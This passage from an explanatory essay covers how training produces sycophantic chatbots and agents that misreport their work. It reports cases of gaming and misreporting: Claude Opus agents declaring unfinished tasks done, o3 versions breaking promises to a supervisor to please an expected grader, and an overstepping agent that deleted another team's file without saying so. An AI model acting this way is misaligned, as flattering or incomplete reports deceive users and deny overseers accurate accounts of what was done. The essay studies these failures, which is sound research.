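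The best-documented case in a commercial product began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, one of which added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable replies. This is unusually direct evidence that rewarding a model for users' approval can make it more sycophantic.

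The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to release the update. Outside users noticed the sycophancy within days. Any single compliment might have seemed sincere, but people could compare replies online and see that the model was equally enthusiastic about every idea, including terrible ones.

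Flattery can also affect what people do next. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less agreeable one.

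People who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on these ratings would therefore reward the harmful replies. The experiments compared two styles of reply rather than a model before and after RLHF, so they show why users' approval is a risky reward but don't measure how much sycophancy training on it produces.

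### Persuasion

A model can also persuade people of errors they didn't already believe. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied what makes chatbots persuasive in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers measured changes in people's opinions and assessed the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the chatbots' claims.

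The persuasion was deliberate, since the researchers instructed the models to change people's minds and gave some of them extra training to do so. In one method, the chatbot wrote at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

Training chatbots to persuade increased their effect on people's opinions by as much as 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual generally mattered less. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims and evidence. However, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, when the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

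A likely explanation is that a model uses up the good evidence and then keeps making claims, some of them false. The false claims may then be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people change their minds. The study measured shifts in opinion and the accuracy of the conversation, but it didn't test whether people came to believe each false claim, so it can't show that the false claims persuaded them.

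The link with RLHF is indirect, because ordinary preference training rewards replies that people like, whether or not they change anyone's mind. Hackenburg's study shows that accuracy can fall when developers optimise for persuasion and the reward doesn't account for accuracy. Wen and colleagues' experiment on unintended sophistry is closer to ordinary training, but much smaller.

Persuasive chatbots can also be accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello and colleagues had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false. However, good evidence against popular conspiracy theories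 is plentiful, and persuasion and accuracy are most likely to conflict when the evidence for a position is thin.

### Preference training and calibrated confidence

RLHF can also reduce false statements. InstructGPT, the standard example, made things up about half as often as GPT-3, and it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions.

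The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of RLHF, because InstructGPT had supervised fine-tuning first. In Ouyang and colleagues' results, the model with only supervised fine-tuning made things up less often than the finished InstructGPT, so the improvement came before reinforcement learning, which reversed some of it. Moon, by contrast, found that preference tuning itself improved all four open models' scores under a rule that penalised wrong answers, even though it made their probabilities on multiple-choice questions more extreme.

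Developers can also reward calibration directly. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The first term rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right, and the second is smallest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. If that probability is 0.7, a model that claims certainty averages a reward of 0.40, while one that states 70% averages 0.49.

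This method improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness made calibration worse. A reward for correct answers that ignores stated confidence can therefore make a model overconfident, as can training for human approval.

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that needs no answer key. It rewards responses in which the model's own probabilities single out one answer more clearly. This improved calibration on mathematical and multiple-choice questions without harming accuracy, but it can work only if those probabilities already contain good information about which answers are right. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) took preference-tuned models and trained them further to improve their calibration. On Llama 3.1 and OLMo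 2 models, this reduced calibration error more than adjusting the temperature did.

Such training can be fragile. Moon trained one of the open models to answer only when its estimated chance of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training, the model answered 1% of questions. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered more than 93%. The same method worked better on a second model, which scored above zero at the same threshold, so the failure may have been specific to the first model or to how Moon trained it.

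## Agents that report success on unfinished work

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line, and then reports what it did. Someone who leaves an agent to program for several hours may read only the report, so the agent can hide a failure by not mentioning it.

Agents also help test whether hidden failure comes from human approval in particular. Developers train them heavily with automatic graders, such as programs that run software tests, and the test results don't depend on how confident a report sounds. If agents trained this way still hide failures, any imperfect grader may be enough to cause the problem. But an agent can also leave work unfinished without noticing, because the work is too hard for it.

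### One researcher's experience with Claude Opus

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes such failures in detail. It is mostly about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two Anthropic models that the author used for long programming and research tasks.

On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left out some of what the author had asked for and then said it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where no one could tell at a glance whether the work was complete. Its reports often listed at length what it had done, sometimes with check marks, and left out or played down the rest. Opus 4.6 still did this, but less.

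One agent ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported that the task was done. Another agent wrote questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions themselves contained the answer to one of the steps. When the author asked to see some of the data, the agent presented a neatly formatted sample without comment, but it pointed out the problem immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

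The author calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of actual success. The term doesn't imply that the models are following a plan. The author suspects the behavior comes from a mix of habits that scored well in training, and hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. The author thinks the most likely cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. Training may have rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them.

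The problem was hard to fix with instructions. When Opus 4.5 was required to go through a checklist before stopping and then state that it had thoroughly completed the task, it sometimes made the statement without having done the work. Having another AI system review the work helped more, but agents' write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer that they had achieved things they hadn't. Agents that cheated got less done but looked better, so the reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to progress.

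Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately when its agents had already used regular reviews to decide what to do next. This fits the selection argument, since work that has passed one reviewer is likely to pass a similar one.

This is one person's experience, informed by conversations with other users, and the post has no systematic count of how often the models misreported their work. The author gave the models unusually difficult tasks, often ones that were hard to check, and let them run unsupervised for long periods. The author expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming where a person stays closely involved, and isn't sure how many of the failures were due to a lack of ability. But the post leaves out any failures the author never discovered.

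The author also forecast a roughly 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. Both figures assume tasks as hard for the new models as these were for Opus. The author thought similar behaviour would very likely persist in work whose quality even experts disagree about.

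### Four questions about an unfinished job

Four questions help to distinguish a learned appearance of success from inability.

| Question | Expected from inability | Expected from a learned appearance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model admit the gap when asked? | Often not, because it hasn't noticed the gap | It may describe the gap accurately, having left it out of the report |
| Do omissions cluster where checks are weak? | They cluster where the work is hard | They cluster where nobody checks, even if the work is easy |
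| Does a changed grader change the behaviour? | Hardly | Yes |
| Does more capability remove it? | Yes, on the same tasks | Not necessarily, and reports may become more convincing |

In the post's longest example, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to "async" code, which lets a program set one job aside while it waits and work on another. The model wrote a plan that included making the program interruptible at various points and testing the changes.

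Opus 4.5 then added async versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It didn't add the interruptions or do any testing. The existing tests all passed because they tested code that hadn't changed. Its report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility, which made the unfinished work sound deliberate.

When the author asked how things worked, the model didn't mention that it hadn't converted the program. It said so when the author asked directly. This suggests that it had access to the information, but the question may have prompted it to look at the code again and notice the gap for the first time. In that case, it had failed to check its work but hadn't concealed anything.

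An admission is also weak evidence if the model would have admitted to a gap even when there was none. Claude 1.3 usually admitted to mistakes when users challenged its correct answers. In a smaller example from the Redwood post, a model asked to review some work for issues took the request as a hint that there was one, and repeatedly asked where it was. Although the admission about the async code was true, a proper test would put the same question to agents that had finished the job.

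The pattern of omissions fits both explanations. The model skipped the parts that were hard to test, and leaving the old code in place guaranteed that the old tests would pass. But those parts were also harder to do, since adding a new function next to an old one is easy, while switching a whole program over to the new functions can break it in many places. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to compare how often the model skips tested and untested parts of equal difficulty.

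In this example, the author changed the instructions but not the grader. The user explicitly told the model to remove the old versions and use async everywhere, but it still didn't finish, and again didn't say so. That looks more like inability, since the user had made clear what would count as success. The author suggests another explanation: the old tests may have relied on the old functions, and training had punished the model for altering tests or making them fail. That is a guess about Anthropic's training that the example can't confirm.

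Evidence from the next model, Opus 4.6, suggests that at least the omissions were due to inability. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early as it ran out of space in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The author attributes the improvement mainly to the window's growth from 200,000 tokens to a million. The author saw more cheating from Opus 4.6, but had also started giving it harder tasks.

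Failure rates are also hard to compare across models when the tasks keep getting harder, because a model tested at the limit of its ability will always fail some tasks, however capable it becomes. A better measure is the share of failures that the model reports without being asked. By this measure, an agent that fails 30% of its tasks but reports every failure does better than one that fails 5% and reports none, even though it is less capable.

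Inability explains why the async job was unfinished better than it explains why the report made it sound finished. The model didn't need more programming skill to write "the program still uses the old functions". It may have lost track of what it had done, or imitated the way programmers describe their changes. But the same kind of omission appears in several of the author's other examples, including one where the agent had just received the script's error messages, so a learned habit seems more likely than unrelated slips.

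### Changing what the grader wants

The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues is relevant to the third question. To change each version's beliefs, they trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles, about what an automatic code grader rewarded and what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted. They could have put this information in the prompt, but a capable model might have recognised such a prompt as a test.

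They made two copies of the model for each comparison. In one comparison, the first copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while users preferred single ones, and the second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs with mostly double quotation marks, the gap is

R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double).

The gap is zero if the model ignores both preferences or weighs them equally, and positive if it sides with the grader. For their main results, Højmark and colleagues converted the shares to log-odds, so that gaps near 0% and 100% were comparable with the rest. Using two opposed preferences matters because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume users shared it and follow it for that reason.

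From early to late in o3's training, the average gap grew whenever the grader was one of the two parties in conflict. It changed much less for conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just better at following preferences in general.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

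| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so inability can't explain its result. The 87% rate of broken promises was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so by default it behaved much as if it expected a grader that rewarded only finished tasks. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

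The tests also included models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On short tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for one such model, compared with 33 for the model it was based on. For a second such model, the gap was only 15 points, compared with 2 for the model it was based on.

The evidence about ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, without the safety training a released model would have. Most of the tasks were short, and on two of the four main programming tests the trend was weaker and less certain. The extra training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unmeasured ways. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects its grader to reward, but it doesn't show why Claude Opus oversold its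 work.

### Why serving the grader spreads

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. Like *Physics of RL*, it predicts that more varied training favours reward-seeking over narrower habits, though its prediction is for a fixed amount of computing power.

A simplified example shows why variety in training environments matters. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the odds of any strategy that succeeded in it by 1.01, and that there are 1,000 rounds. If all the rounds take place in one environment, the odds of a trick that works only there and of a general habit of working out what the grader will reward both rise about 21,000-fold. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick works in only ten rounds, so its odds rise by about 10%, while the general habit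 works in all 1,000 and its odds still rise about 21,000-fold.

But doing the job properly also works in many environments, so variety should favour it just as much as serving the grader, as long as graders reward only work that succeeds. Serving the grader gains an advantage wherever a grader accepts work that only looks successful. Højmark and colleagues add that training can't favour one strategy over the other where both lead to the same behaviour, so adding more environments with accurate graders wouldn't necessarily remove a habit of serving the grader.

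### Tests and readers

Hidden failure does not require human approval. The grader in o3's invented documents was a program, and the cheating models that Redwood trained had learned from automatic software tests. Wen and colleagues' programming model had also learned from such tests, and its errors became harder to catch than those of the version trained for true correctness. People approved of the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object, but a program judging from the same camera angle could have made the same mistake.

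Human approval may still affect how a failure looks. A grader that only runs tests can reward code that passes them without doing what the user wanted, but it never reads the agent's report, so it can't directly reward the agent for describing an unfinished job as an "additive approach". Training can reward reassuring wording only if a person, a reward model or another language model acting as a judge reads it. The reports that the Redwood author describes, with their long lists and check marks, look more like the result of grading that included the reports, although a model could also have picked up the style by imitating people's progress reports.

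### Cheating in newer models

Several months after the Redwood post, two organisations published tests of how often newer agents cheat, which is easier to count than overselling. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had instructed the models to cheat. Another language model searched the records for violations and may have missed some, so AISI treats its figures as minimum estimates.

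All five of the leading models that AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). In the Redwood author's experience, by contrast, a direct question usually got an honest answer. The results may differ because admitting to a broken rule is more likely to count against a model than admitting to an unfinished task. The first diagnostic question therefore has a limit, since a denial can mean either that the model doesn't know what it did or that it is hiding the failure more thoroughly.

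In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives cheating rates for 20 models. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and agents attempt each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

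OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

Small differences between these rates may not mean much. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not the one between 4.1% and 62.8%.

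The low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models lend some support to the Redwood author's forecast. They also show that a model can go through modern training and still rarely cheat on tasks like these. But the models differ in both capability and training, so we can't tell from the rates which was responsible. The test also doesn't cover everything in the forecast. An agent that skips the hardest third of a research project and writes a glowing summary may not have broken any rule, and the author expected this kind of work to improve last.

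A low cheating rate could also mean that a model has learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that tests detect. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them directly. But developers use their own tests to reduce cheating, and any violation those tests consistently miss could remain. To rule this out, somebody would need to examine a sample of apparently clean runs in much more detail than the test does.

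### Mathematics with proofs that a computer can check

Hidden failure should be less of a problem where checks are strong, and mathematics has some of the strongest. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that many of the proofs also come in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. About 45% of the manuscripts had some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

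In Lean, a proof with a faulty step doesn't compile, and the computer produces an error message. The failure is about as obvious as MYCIN's "unrecognized response", and a model can't avoid it by describing the step more confidently.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. A sign error is easy to miss in a long paper, but Lean would have rejected any step that relied on it. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

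The error was found so quickly partly because a written proof contains the whole argument, so any specialist who reads it can check it for mistakes. The report on the async job didn't include the program, and the author discovered the problem only by trying the code.

OpenAI's release gives little evidence of how honestly the model reports its failures. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the model claimed to have solved one of the other problems, or how many false claims OpenAI's researchers removed before the release.

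A computer check also covers only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. Xena gives the example of a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false as written. Lean accepts it as meaningful but would reject any attempt to prove it. Accidentally writing conditions that contradict each other is more dangerous, because the theorem then applies to nothing and a valid proof of it may take one line.

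For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the blog's author suspects that the company published before all the Lean versions were finished. But a reader who saw the Lean code listed with a paper could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

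Comparing the two statements is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, but not always. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove.
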